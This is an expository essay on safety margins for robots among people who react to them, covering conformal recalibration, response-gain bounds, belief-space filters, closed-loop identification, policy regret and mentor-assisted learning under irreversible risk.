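A robot that moves among pedestrians has to avoid collisions from the start, whereas a bank can survive a few rounds of bad forecasts while its model settles. Roboticists have therefore looked for safety margins that still hold when people react to a change in the robot's behaviour. This work is the closest robotics has come to the general problem of an agent that changes its own surroundings.

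### How a margin undermines itself

A hypothetical delivery robot passes people on a pavement. Its model predicts that they will walk straight on, but they step aside, and they step further the closer the robot comes. The engineers first run the robot with a 2 m margin and find that 95% of people stay within 0.5 m of their predicted paths, so they cut the margin to 0.5 m. The robot now passes closer, so people step further aside, and covering 95% of them would take a margin of 1.25 m. The 0.5 m figure was correct for a robot that kept 2 m away.

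Let q(*r*) be the error that covers 95% of people when the robot keeps a margin *r*. On this pavement, q(*r*) = 1.5 − 0.5*r*. If the engineers start with a margin of 2 m and always reset it to the last error they measured, the margin changes to 0.5, 1.25, 0.88 and 1.06 m, and approaches 1 m. Every other margin, starting with 0.5 m, is too small.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. The guarantee of conformal prediction no longer applies because the new margin makes new cases unlike the old ones. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a paper on adaptive cruise control, suggests either recalibrating on fresh data or finding another bound on the shift.

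Engineers could also reweight the old data to match the new policy. But *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that the quantities this requires are hard to evaluate in practice, especially for high-dimensional data. Filters that continuously adjust their margins in response to recent errors avoid this calculation, but they generally guarantee coverage only on average over the long run.

### Recalibrating after every deployment

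In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Allen Binny and Anushri Dixit calibrate again after each change. Each fresh batch of interactions gives a new estimate q̂, and the margin *q* moves part of the way towards it:

q_next = (1 − w)·q + w·q̂,

where *w* is between 0 and 1. The loop stops once the margin barely changes.

Binny and Dixit prove that recalibration converges if the product of two sensitivities, L_MPC · L_CP, is below 1. L_MPC is the most that the distribution of everyone's movements can shift per unit change in the margin, and L_CP is the most that the calculated margin can change per unit of that shift. The condition plays the same role as εβ/γ < 1 in repeated retraining.

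They argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions, which seems optimistic for a margin based on a high percentile. Suppose 96% of pedestrians stray 0.2 m from the prediction and 4% stray 3 m, so a margin that covers 95% of them is 0.2 m. If the share who stray 3 m grows to 6%, the margin has to be 3 m. The distribution has moved by only 0.02 × 2.8 = 0.056 m in earth mover's distance, but the margin has moved by 2.8 m, 50 times as far. L_MPC would then have to be below 1/50.

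Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles that had to cross each other's paths. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle test, while all of them did in the three-vehicle test. A run counted as a success if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds without a collision. A "miss" in the table means that another vehicle's real position fell outside the predicted region.

| Method | Success, two vehicles | Collisions | Misses (target 15%) | Success, three vehicles | Collisions | Misses (target 10%) |
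|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 57.0% | 43.0% | – | 24.5% | 35.2% | – |
| One calibration | 90.5% | 0% | 0.3% | 88.5% | 2.3% | 40.4% |
| Repeated recalibration | 96.5% | 0.5% | 12.4% | 87.5% | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| Repeated recalibration and retraining of the predictor | 97.0% | 1.5% | 4.1% | 97.0% | 0% | 7.1% |

With two vehicles, a single calibration made the robot overcautious. It never crashed, but it strayed about twice as far from its reference path as the recalibrated versions did, and in 9.5% of runs it didn't reach its goal in time. Recalibration removed most of these failures, but the robot then collided once in 200 runs, or three times when the engineers also retrained the predictor.

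With three vehicles, the same procedure made the margin too narrow instead of too wide. The margin from a single calibration failed to cover 40.4% of positions, compared with a target of 10%. So we can't tell from the original data whether the margin will turn out too wide or too narrow. Only the version that also retrained its predictor met the target.

Results are worse in the rounds before the margin settles. In the two-vehicle test with recalibration alone, the second margin missed 16.6% of positions, and 6.5% of runs ended in a collision. With three vehicles and retraining, the miss rate was 71.3% in the first round, then 26.8%, 12.3% and 7.1% in the next three. The safety guarantee applies only to the settled margin, so the earlier rounds should be run in a simulator.

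The three-vehicle loop without retraining didn't stay settled either. When Binny and Dixit ran it past its stopping point, the margins started to change again and oscillated, which they take as a sign that the fixed point is unstable. The oscillation was stronger with larger values of *w*.

A steeper reaction on the pavement would produce the same pattern. If q(r) were 3 − 1.2r, full updates starting from 1 m would give margins of 1.8, 0.84, 1.99 and 0.61 m, each further from the balance point of 1.36 m. With *w* = 0.5, the margin would go to 1.4 m, then 1.36 m, and stay there.

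### A margin that allows for the next reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want each margin to be safe from the first run. Suppose the robot has been running with a margin *r*, fresh data give an error quantile *q*, and the engineers are considering a new margin r_next. The new margin will change the robot's plan, which will change how people move. The method assumes that the plan changes by at most L_U for each metre the margin changes, and that people's paths change by at most β for each unit of change in the plan.

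The product κ = β · L_U is the response gain, a bound on how much people's behaviour shifts for each metre by which the filter changes its margin. No prediction error can then grow by more than κ·|r_next − r|, so the new margin is large enough if

r_next ≥ q + κ·|r_next − r|.

The unknown r_next appears on both sides because a larger change in the margin requires a larger allowance for the reaction to it. The smallest solution depends on whether the margin has room to shrink:

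r_next = (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q ≤ r

r_next = (q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q > r and κ < 1

In their test with quadcopters, the first margin was 8 m, the measured error was about 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The first formula gives (1.31 + 4.8)/1.6 = 3.82 m, which matches the margin they report. Ordinary recalibration would have reduced the margin to 1.31 m in one step.

On the pavement, people's deviation grows by 0.5 m for each metre the margin shrinks, so the correct κ is 0.5. Starting from a margin of r = 2 m and a deviation of q = 0.5 m, the rule reaches the balance point of 1 m in one step, and the margin is never too small. If the engineers overestimate κ at 0.8, the margin is 1.17 m when 0.92 m would be enough, and it keeps shrinking safely in later rounds. If they underestimate κ at 0.2, the margin is 0.75 m, which is too small because people then deviate by up to 1.13 m.

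The rule also improves on monthly retraining, which raised the margin only gradually from 1 m towards 2 m when drivers encroached by 1 m plus half the margin. With κ = 0.5, the second formula raises it from 1 m to (1.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 2 m in one step. But the first margin was still too small, and the rule can only correct that afterwards.

### When no margin is large enough

A margin that has proved too small becomes harder to repair as κ rises. If r = 2 m and q = 2.5 m, the new margin has to be 3.25 m with κ = 0.6, and 7 m with κ = 0.9. With κ at 1 or more, no margin satisfies the rule. A margin of *r* or less fails because it is already below *q*. For a wider margin, subtracting *r* from both sides gives

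r_next − r ≥ (q − r) + κ·(r_next − r).

Since κ is at least 1, the last term alone is at least as large as the left-hand side. Because q − r is also positive, the inequality cannot hold. This means each extra metre of margin could cause at least a metre of extra error.

Software that applied the formula anyway might not reveal the problem. With κ = 1.5, it returns (2.5 − 3)/(1 − 1.5) = 1 m, which looks like an ordinary margin, but the rule would require at least 4 m for a change of that size. An engineer has to check κ before using the second formula and have another response ready, such as taking the robot off the street.

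No margin is adequate for the drivers who encroach by 1 + 1.2r metres. In other cases, the rule may fail to find a safe margin even if one exists, because κ is only an upper bound and people may react less. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also offer a version that calculates how much the robot's plan would change for each candidate margin, instead of relying on L_U. This takes many more planning runs, so they left it out of the quadcopter test.

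*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the idea to teams of robots that carry a load or track a target together. Errors within a team depend on each other, so the method gives each type of robot a single score per mission. The score can allow for a set number of failures, for example by requiring only four out of five robots to stay within their error bounds. The guarantee holds after each update, which Cherenson and Panagou contrast with earlier work that proved only convergence to a fixed point. A team of robots is a favourable case because its designers wrote the rules for how the robots react to each other.

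### A pedestrian and five quadcopters

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues first simulated a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it, faster when the car is closer. They deliberately left this reaction out of the model. The method surrounds the predicted path with a tube whose radius is the margin, and is designed so that the whole real path stays inside the tube in at least 90% of runs. It sets a new margin after every 1,000 runs.

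With the κ rule, the radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78, and coverage stayed at the target throughout. Plain recalibration, which sets r_next = q, had coverage near zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the radius stabilised. Two methods that calibrated only once kept a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage also fell to near zero. They had lower planning costs because the car could take a more direct path.

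This pedestrian always steps away from the car, so a path can leave the tube on the safe side, and near-zero coverage does not mean that nearly every run ended in a collision. But the prediction behind the filter's guarantee failed, and the same failure would be much more dangerous with a pedestrian who reacted by stepping forward.

In the other test, one quadcopter flew among five others, using a barrier-function filter that included the margin. There were 200 runs for each update. The margin fell from 8 m to 3.82 m and reached about 1.02 m by the fifth update, while the reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. But there were no collisions under any of the four rules, including plain recalibration and the two with fixed margins. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other quadcopters had learned to fly among neighbours that avoid collisions, so they hardly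 reacted to changes in the margin. The test is good evidence that the rule can make a cautious robot more efficient, but it provides little evidence about whether the rule prevents crashes.

### What the κ rule takes for granted

The method needs an initial margin that is already safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough to be safe under any policy the robot might run. That is easy in a simulator with 8 m of free space around a quadcopter, but a delivery robot that kept 8 m from everybody couldn't enter most streets.

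It also needs plenty of data for every update. Since a batch may be unrepresentative, the method aims for a lower miss rate than the target α. With *n* runs and 95% confidence, it uses

α − √(ln 20 / 2n).

For a target of 10%, this leaves 6.1% with 1,000 runs and 1.3% with 200. With fewer than 150 runs, nothing is left and the method gives no margin. A target of 1% would take about 15,000 runs per update. The 95% confidence applies to each update separately, so over 20 updates the chance that at least one margin misses its target could be as high as 64%.

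The runs have to be independent, and the pedestrian's rule for reacting has to stay the same throughout. The simulated pedestrian responds to how the car drives, but follows the same equation in every run. The environment's response rule therefore doesn't change, and the problem arises because the model leaves out the car. Real people on a street would get used to a robot long before it had passed them 200 times. If they learn that it always yields, their behaviour in later runs will differ from that in earlier ones, and κ may have changed as well.

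Estimating κ is difficult even when the response rule is fixed. A bound derived from the equations of motion compounds at every time step. If a difference can grow by 10% per step, it can grow 117-fold in 50 steps and nearly 14,000-fold in 100. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore suggest estimating both sensitivities from data by trying a range of margins and taking the steepest change between any two. This adds another chance of error to the guarantee. Outside a simulator, the method would also require running the robot with small margins before anyone knew whether they were safe.

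Abrupt decisions are a further problem because the proof assumes that a small change in the car's movement causes a proportionately limited change in the pedestrian's path. Someone at a kerb either crosses or waits. If 10 cm of extra margin changes that decision, and the two paths end up 3 m apart, κ must be at least 30. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues themselves use a pedestrian's decision to cross as an example of how the car's driving changes behaviour.

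The proof that the margins converge requires κ below 1/3, but the quadcopter test used 0.6. When the margin has to widen, each update can multiply its distance from the stable margin by as much as 2κ/(1 − κ), which is 3 when κ is 0.6. When the margin shrinks, an intermediate step of the proof gives a factor of 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75. The quadcopters' margin started far too wide and shrank, which probably explains why it settled anyway. The safety guarantee for each update doesn't depend on convergence, but when κ is 0.6, the proof doesn't show that a margin that has to widen will ever settle.

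### Planning for what the robot will learn

A robot that uses a single safety margin becomes more cautious after any prediction error, even when the error comes from a pedestrian making room for it. It then backs away from space it could have used. Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, train a network to estimate which pedestrians are reacting to the robot. The robot drives more boldly near those pedestrians and cautiously near the rest. Its paths were 16.7% shorter on average than those of the purely cautious policy.

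In simulation, the estimates were correct 84.8% of the time on average, but only 77.1% when pedestrians could switch between reacting and not reacting at any moment. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, balanced accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The method doesn't guarantee safety, and wrongly predicting that someone will yield can cause a collision.

A belief-space safety filter includes such guesses in the safety calculation itself. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a car approaching a person who is crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 m/s in either direction along the crossing, or a Segway rider, who can reach 8 m/s in one direction. An ordinary worst-case filter always allows for both. The belief-space filter tracks the probability of each type and ignores any type whose probability is below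 a threshold, here 20%.

Suppose the car starts with even odds that a person is a pedestrian or a Segway rider, then detects a movement that is four times as likely from a pedestrian. The probability of a Segway rider falls to 20%, so the filter still allows for one. After another such movement, the probability falls to about 6%, and the filter plans for someone who can cover 2 m in the next second instead of 8 m. If later movements raise the probability above 20% again, the filter goes back to allowing for the higher speed.

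The calculation also takes account of how the probabilities will change. The filter's state *z* combines the physical situation *x* with the robot's beliefs. In its simplest form, the value of a state is

V(z) = min{ g(x), max_u min_o V(z_next) },

where g(x) measures the distance to failure and is negative after a collision. The robot chooses the action *u* that gives the best outcome, while the person chooses the worst action *o* among those the filter still considers possible. The safe set consists of all states with V(z) ≥ 0. Because z_next includes the updated beliefs, the filter can tell whether the robot will recognise a dangerous person in time to respond.

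It can also choose actions to gain information. In one simulated run, the person alternated between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements to hide which type they were. The car turned left, which made the person move in a way that showed they were a pedestrian. It then turned right and passed safely in front of them. The robot learns from people's reactions here, whereas the κ rule treats them only as a possible source of error.

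### When the person doesn't fit the assumptions

The guarantee assumes that before a person takes an action, the robot already gives a high enough probability to at least one type that could take it. Hu and colleagues call this the inference hypothesis. They tested what happens when it is false by having the simulated person act like types to which the car gave probabilities as low as 5%. Each figure below comes from 1,000 trials. In the small test, the person could move only along a line, and the computer could solve the equation accurately. The larger test had 18 state variables, and they used reinforcement learning to approximate the solution. "Unfinished" includes failures and runs that took too long.

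| Filter | Small test, hypothesis true | Small test, hypothesis false | Larger test, hypothesis true | Larger test, hypothesis false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most likely type | 11% failed, 4.5 s | 16.4% failed, 4.5 s | 40.7% failed, 40.7% unfinished | 62.5% failed, 62.5% unfinished |
| Drops unlikely types but doesn't plan for learning | 3.1% failed, 5.2 s | 3.7% failed, 5.1 s | 31.2% failed, 39.5% unfinished | 51.3% failed, 53.6% unfinished |
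| Belief-space filter | 0% failed, 4.7 s | 3.3% failed, 4.8 s | 5.7% failed, 5.9% unfinished | 36.4% failed, 36.4% unfinished |
| Worst-case filter | 0% failed, 6.3 s | 0% failed, 6.3 s | 22.3% failed, 84.6% unfinished | 8.1% failed, 84.4% unfinished |

In the small test, when the person behaved as the belief-space filter assumed, that filter had no failures and was about a quarter faster than the worst-case filter. When the person didn't, it failed in 3.3% of trials, while the worst-case filter still had no failures. In the larger test, the belief-space filter's failure rate rose from 5.7% to 36.4% when the person violated its assumptions. The worst-case filter failed in only 8.1% of those trials, but largely because it seldom got across the road in time.

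Unlike most pedestrians, these opponents were trying to cause a crash. When the simulated person instead walked a little erratically toward a goal, the belief-space filter failed in 0.5% of trials and the worst-case filter in 5.2%.

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) gives a statistical guarantee that doesn't need the inference hypothesis. The method runs the filter from 20,000 random starting states, counts the failures, and calculates an upper limit that the true failure rate is very unlikely to exceed. With 438 failures, it certified the filter as safe in at least 97.34% of cases, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the certificate is wrong. The robot misjudged the person in 475 of the 20,000 trials, and 338 of those 475 ended in failure. When it judged the person correctly, it failed in about 0.5% of trials.

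Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognise starting states in which the robot is likely to misjudge the person, and certified the filter only for the remaining states. There were 107 failures in another 20,000 trials, and the certified figure rose to 99.21%. The robot had misjudged the person in 101 of those failures. The classifier rejects roughly one in twenty states, and in these the robot has to use a more cautious filter or hand over control.

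For the certificate, Hu assumes that using the filter doesn't change the distribution of interactions, but acknowledges that this may be false when the robot's filtered actions substantially influence the other person. All the trials used one fixed simulated opponent. The certificate wouldn't cover people who changed their habits because of the filter, though Hu points to the two recalibration methods as a promising way to extend it.

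### Preparing for any reaction

A worst-case filter avoids this circularity because it already allows for every physically possible reaction. In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained such a filter against a simulated adversary and installed it in a four-legged robot. The robot played a touchdown game against a human, in which it lost immediately if it fell over, left the field or caused a collision. It avoided all three in eight of ten rounds as attacker and nine of ten as defender, against human tactics it had not encountered in training. The paper's theorem assumes a perfect filter, but this one failed to keep the robot safe in three of the twenty rounds.

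The filter also changes the environment in which the robot's own policy acts. When Wu and colleagues added the same filter to policies that had learned without one, those policies became safer, by up to 22 percentage points in one version of the game, but hardly won more often, because they kept proposing actions that the filter overrode. In that version, the policy trained with the filter won 76.5% of its simulated games, while the best policy given the filter after training won 53.5%.

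### A sixth condition

Among people and machines that react, a filter has to meet the five conditions for adaptive filters and one more:

6. **The response to policy changes is bounded.** When the filter changes its margin or the robot's policy, the people and machines around it change their behaviour by no more than a known amount, and that amount is small enough for a margin to cover.

Fast learning can't replace this condition. If every extra metre of margin drew a robot's neighbours 1.2 m closer, the robot would never find a safe margin, even if it measured their new behaviour instantly and perfectly after each change. Engineers also need the bound before they change the policy, because there are no data yet on how people react to the new one.

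Each method gets its bound from a different source. Binny and Dixit assume a limit on the product of two sensitivities, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume a value for κ. Hu and colleagues list the actions open to each type of person, while a worst-case filter relies on physical limits alone. Physical limits are the most dependable source over short periods. A pedestrian with a top speed of 2 m/s can move at most 2 m in a second, whatever they believe about the robot, but over a minute the limit is 120 m, which rules out almost nothing.

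## What an agent can learn about its own effects

A robot's logs, however long, may not give an engineer a bound on how people respond to the robot. An adaptive filter learns from data gathered under the policy it is filtering. If that policy always reacts to the same situation in the same way, the data contain no examples of the robot acting differently in that situation.

### Models that agree until the policy changes

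Suppose a car tries to keep a constant gap to a neighbouring car. Let x be the error in the gap, in metres, and u the car's correction. One step later the error is

x′ = a·x + b·u.

Here *a* describes how the error would develop if the car did nothing, and *b* is the car's influence on it, including the neighbour's reaction. The car's policy is u = −0.7x, and in its logs the error halves at every step. The filter then changes the policy to u = −0.2x, because large corrections would take the car too close to a cyclist.

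| Model | Prediction under u = −0.7x | Prediction under u = −0.2x | A 1 m error after five steps of u = −0.2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.2, b = 1 | 0.5x | 1.0x | 1 m |
| a = 0.85, b = 0.5 | 0.5x | 0.75x | 0.24 m |
| a = 1.9, b = 2 | 0.5x | 1.5x | 7.6 m |

All three models fit the logs perfectly, but they disagree about whether the gentler policy is safe. A model in which the car has no influence at all (a = 0.5, b = 0) fits them too. So does every other pair with a = 0.5 + 0.7b. For a policy u = −kx, such a model predicts

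x′ = (0.5 + (0.7 − k)·b)·x,

and *b* drops out when k = 0.7. The logs therefore reveal nothing about *b*, which matters more the further the filter moves the policy. Random disturbances don't help, because u still follows x exactly. Conformal prediction doesn't help either, since all these models have the same past errors and would get the same margin.

Control engineers have known about this problem for decades. It arises in what they call closed-loop identification, which means learning a system's dynamics while a controller is running. With several state variables, *a* and *b* become matrices A and B, and the policy becomes a feedback matrix L. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) notes that observing the states then reveals at best the combination A + BL. The same difficulty affects power grids. *Closed Loop Load Model Identification Using Small Disturbance Data* (2019) points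 out that identification isn't feasible under constant feedback without an external disturbance.

Changing the policy solves the problem, but only after the filter has relied on the model. If the car runs u = −0.2x for a while and its error grows by half at each step, then *b* must be (1.5 − 0.5)/0.5 = 2.

### Good control produces poor data

A policy that works well often keeps the agent from learning what it needs to know. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026) describes how an agent can lose the information it needs for good control by following a nearly optimal policy.

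In the gap example, suppose each step has a penalty of 0.56x² + u². If the true model is a = 1.2 and b = 1, the car's current policy, u = −0.7x, is best. If a = 0.85 and b = 0.5, the best policy is about u = −0.4x, and if a = 1.9 and b = 2, it is about u = −0.8x. While the car follows u = −0.7x, it can't find out which of these policies is best.

*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) analyzes how this ignorance affects regret in linear systems close to a known model. Regret here is the total performance lost relative to a controller that knows the true dynamics. If some change in the dynamics is undetectable under the optimal policy but requires a different policy, worst-case regret grows as √T over T steps. If every undetectable change leaves the optimal policy the same, regret need only grow as log T. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, these rates give regrets of about 1,000 and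 14.

An agent can therefore be ignorant of some of its effects without performing worse. For example, if errors in the gap vanished by themselves within one step (a = 0), the best correction would be zero whatever the value of *b*. But a safety filter needs to know *b* even when the best policy doesn't depend on it, because the filter has to predict what happens when it replaces the usual action.

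Learned world models face a related problem. *Bad Habits* (2023) describes "policy confounding", in which an agent's own routine creates misleading correlations in its data. For instance, if a delivery robot always reaches a crossing 20 seconds after setting off, a network can learn to predict the crossing from a timer instead of the camera. *Breaking Habits* (2025) explains that such shortcuts work only along the agent's usual routes. When a safety filter intervenes, it takes the agent off those routes, and the shortcut fails.

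### Actions that steer and probe

In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum proposed dual control, in which an action both controls the system and gathers information about it. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2015) explains that adaptive control considers only past observations, while dual control also considers what future observations will reveal. A dual controller may therefore accept a slightly worse result now to learn something useful for later.

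In the gap example, the car can add a small random push *e* to its usual correction. The error then follows x′ = 0.5x + b·e, so the car can estimate *b* directly from how the error responds to the push. If the random disturbance at each step has standard deviation σ, the standard error of the estimate after N steps is about σ/(e√N).

Let σ be 0.1 m and the true *b* be 1. With pushes of 0.1 in random directions, the agent can estimate *b* to within about 0.1 in 100 steps, but the pushes double the variance of the gap. Pushes of 0.01 raise the variance by only 1%, but the agent then needs 10,000 steps to reach the same precision. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) illustrates the same trade-off with a robot that strayed further from its intended path when the probing signal was stronger.

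Finding the exact best balance requires planning for every possible future measurement, which usually takes too much computation. *Sequential learning and control* (2023) divides the practical methods into those that approximate this calculation and those that use rules to add deliberate probing. The belief-space filter for pedestrians, which plans for what the robot will learn, belongs to the same tradition.

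Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, built a safety filter that takes new measurements when needed, using a car with adaptive cruise control as an example. The filter needs at least one action it can rely on for safety, in this case braking, and it tracks the uncertainty in how the car responds to that action. When the uncertainty reaches a critical level, the filter applies the brakes to take new measurements, even if the vehicle ahead is still far away. This automates the early brake test from the wet-road example. The method avoids the risk of testing actions the car would never need in an emergency.

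Castañeda and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. The theory assumes that their barrier function is valid for the real car and that the brakes will respond in an emergency as they do in a test.

### When people are the system being probed

Probing is harder to justify when it involves people. Suppose the engineers of a delivery robot want to know how much further people step aside for each metre the robot's margin shrinks. They randomly increase or decrease the margin by 0.2 m in each encounter, while people's paths vary by about 0.5 m for other reasons. Measuring the response to within 0.1 m per metre then takes (0.5/(0.2 × 0.1))² = 625 encounters. In about half of them, the robot passes closer than the engineers think it should to people who haven't agreed to take part.

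Testing people can also have lasting effects because they remember the test, whereas brakes cool down after one. Drivers who have seen the car yield may cut in more often, which would change the behavior the experiment was supposed to measure. People who notice that a machine is testing them might also deliberately behave differently.

An agent that tries only small changes to its actions can miss important reactions. For example, a pedestrian who waits at every margin between 1.8 and 2.2 m may step into the road at 1.5 m.

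The most serious limitation of randomly varying a robot's actions from one encounter to the next is that it measures only responses to single actions. Engineers can learn how people react when a robot passes close by, but not how a neighbourhood behaves after a year of robots that always pass close by. To learn that, they have to keep one policy in place until people have adjusted to it, and then do the same with another.

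### Policy regret

Ordinary regret, the score behind the no-regret mixtures used for repeated retraining, also overlooks how people would have adjusted to a different policy. Let f_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the loss in round *t*, between 0 and 1, after the actions x₁ to x_t. Ordinary regret compares the agent's actual actions X₁, …, X_T with the best single action *y*, but keeps the agent's real history up to each round:

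Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − min_y Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this comparison describes an impossible situation. The environment reacts to what the agent did, while the agent somehow gets credit for doing something else. They propose policy regret, in which the alternative action has its own history:

Σ f_t(X₁, …, X_t) − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y)

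In a hypothetical series of 100 encounters, a driver cuts in the first time, and after that only if the car yielded in the previous encounter. When a driver cuts in, the car receives a penalty of 0.5 for the delay if it yields, or 1 for a near miss if it holds course. There is no penalty if nobody cuts in. A car that always yields receives a total penalty of 50. Its ordinary regret is zero, because holding course against the same 100 cut-ins would have brought a penalty of 100. But a car that held course from the start would have received a penalty of 1 in the first encounter and none afterwards, so the yielding car's policy regret is 49.

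Arora and colleagues warn that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by making the alternatives look bad. The yielding car does this by accident, because its habit of yielding makes holding course dangerous.

No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret in every reacting environment. Arora and colleagues prove this by taking any algorithm and picking an action that it chooses in the first round with some probability *p*. They then define an environment where the agent has a loss of 1 in every later round if it started with that action, and no loss otherwise. Over *T* rounds, the agent's expected loss is about *pT*, while always taking any other action gives no loss. With two actions, one of them has a *p* of at least one half, so the agent's expected loss can be at least about *T*/2. Its ordinary regret is zero, since nothing it does after the first round affects its losses.

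The result no longer applies if the environment has bounded memory, which means that the loss depends only on the current action and the *m* actions before it. The agent can then hold each action for a batch of τ rounds, with τ larger than *m*, and learn only from the average loss in each batch. If R(J) is the algorithm's ordinary regret over J rounds, its policy regret over T rounds is at most

τ·R(T/τ) + T·m/τ + τ.

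The middle term covers the first *m* rounds of every batch, when others are still reacting to the previous action. The bound over a million rounds is about 81,000, or 0.08 per round, for the standard algorithm EXP3 with two actions, a memory of 5 rounds and batches of 100. Retraining less often helped in gradually shifting environments for much the same reason.

In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) prove that when an agent chooses whole policies for situations that unfold over many steps, it can learn efficiently only if the others have bounded memory and follow a reaction rule that doesn't change over time. Even then, learning can be infeasible if similar policies provoke unrelated reactions, because the agent may have to try an enormous number of policies. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are about 10³⁰ fixed policies. If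 the others also respond similarly to similar policies, policy regret grows only as √T.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends this to agents that see only part of the situation. The proof separates the model into how the world works and how others react, and an algorithm estimates both parts. The agent keeps one policy for a whole period, but abandons it as soon as the data contradict the model used to choose it. The result no longer requires a strict limit on memory, as long as the influence of old policies decays geometrically.

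These conditions resemble the sixth condition for safety filters, which limits how much people's behaviour can shift when the policy changes. They also show that such a limit isn't enough by itself, because the reaction rule has to stay the same while the agent learns it and the effects of earlier mistakes have to fade. A driver may forget a car that yielded last month, but the effects of a death or a permanent ban on the whole fleet don't fade.

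### Learning too late

If an agent has to try an action to find out that it is catastrophic, the agent learns too late. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls the simplest case the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent may miss Heaven if it avoids unknown actions and may end up in Hell if it tries them. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always recover or that somebody periodically resets it.

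A world model can omit a danger even when its training data contained it. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) considers models that predict only the average next state. It constructs two environments in which the average prediction for a shortcut is the same, but in one the shortcut sometimes traps the agent permanently. A planner that relies on averages has to choose the same route in both. Suppose the shortcut takes 20 units of time, a safe detour takes 24, and an episode lasts 100. If the shortcut in the dangerous environment traps the agent 10% of the time, it takes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 28 units on average. The planner therefore loses an average of 4 units, either by taking the shortcut in the dangerous environment or by taking the detour in the safe one. More data wouldn't help, because the model discards the information that distinguishes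 the two environments.

### Pessimism and a mentor

An agent that can't safely experiment can ask an adviser who knows what its actions would do. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gave an early guarantee for an agent with an adviser, but only for a finite number of possible environments, each with finitely many states.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more general environments. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world models and selects the most probable ones until their total probability reaches β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case value across those models. The mentor chooses the action when it seems likely to do considerably better than the agent, or when every option has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and almost never needs the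 mentor to act.

The safety theorem covers a broad class of events that have never happened. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any given event in this class, even if no designer thought of it. The proof uses the same ambiguity that made the three gap models dangerous. For any event E, there is a model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the data fit this model as well as they fit the true one, so a pessimistic enough agent always takes it into account and either avoids E or leaves the decision to the mentor.

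The probability that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/(c·w), where *w* is the agent's initial belief in the true world model and *c* is the relative weight of the model in which E is disastrous. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 0.1, keeping this bound at or below 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999. If *w* is one in a billion, 1 − β must be at most one in a trillion. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising *w* by starting with a period of mentor-led actions. They acknowledge that the agent is computationally intractable except with very simple models.

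### How often the agent has to ask

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid calculations over all possible worlds. In each round, the agent either acts or asks a mentor, and it tries to maximise the probability of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe. They first show that, without further assumptions, an agent that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would.

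This is because tiny risks add up. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with one safe action and one risky action. The risky action's chance of causing a catastrophe is at most 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000. If the agent acts a million times and asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 9,000 kinds of situation. It then takes the risky action about 450,000 times, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

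The positive result requires that the mentor's policy belong to a class simple enough to learn, and that what Plaut and colleagues call local generalization holds, meaning that advice for one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Their agent follows a standard learning algorithm in familiar situations and asks the mentor when the current situation is too different from any in which the mentor recommended the proposed action. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks approaches zero, and so does its total extra risk compared with the mentor.

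This comparison, like ordinary regret, evaluates the mentor in the situations that the agent's own actions led to. If the car's habits have made drivers aggressive, the mentor has to deal with aggressive drivers too, and the agent isn't penalised for making them aggressive. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues removes this weakness by comparing the agent with a mentor who starts from the same point but reaches different situations. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven is then penalised for every later step. The agent's average loss relative to the mentor and its rate of questions still approach zero, without any resets.

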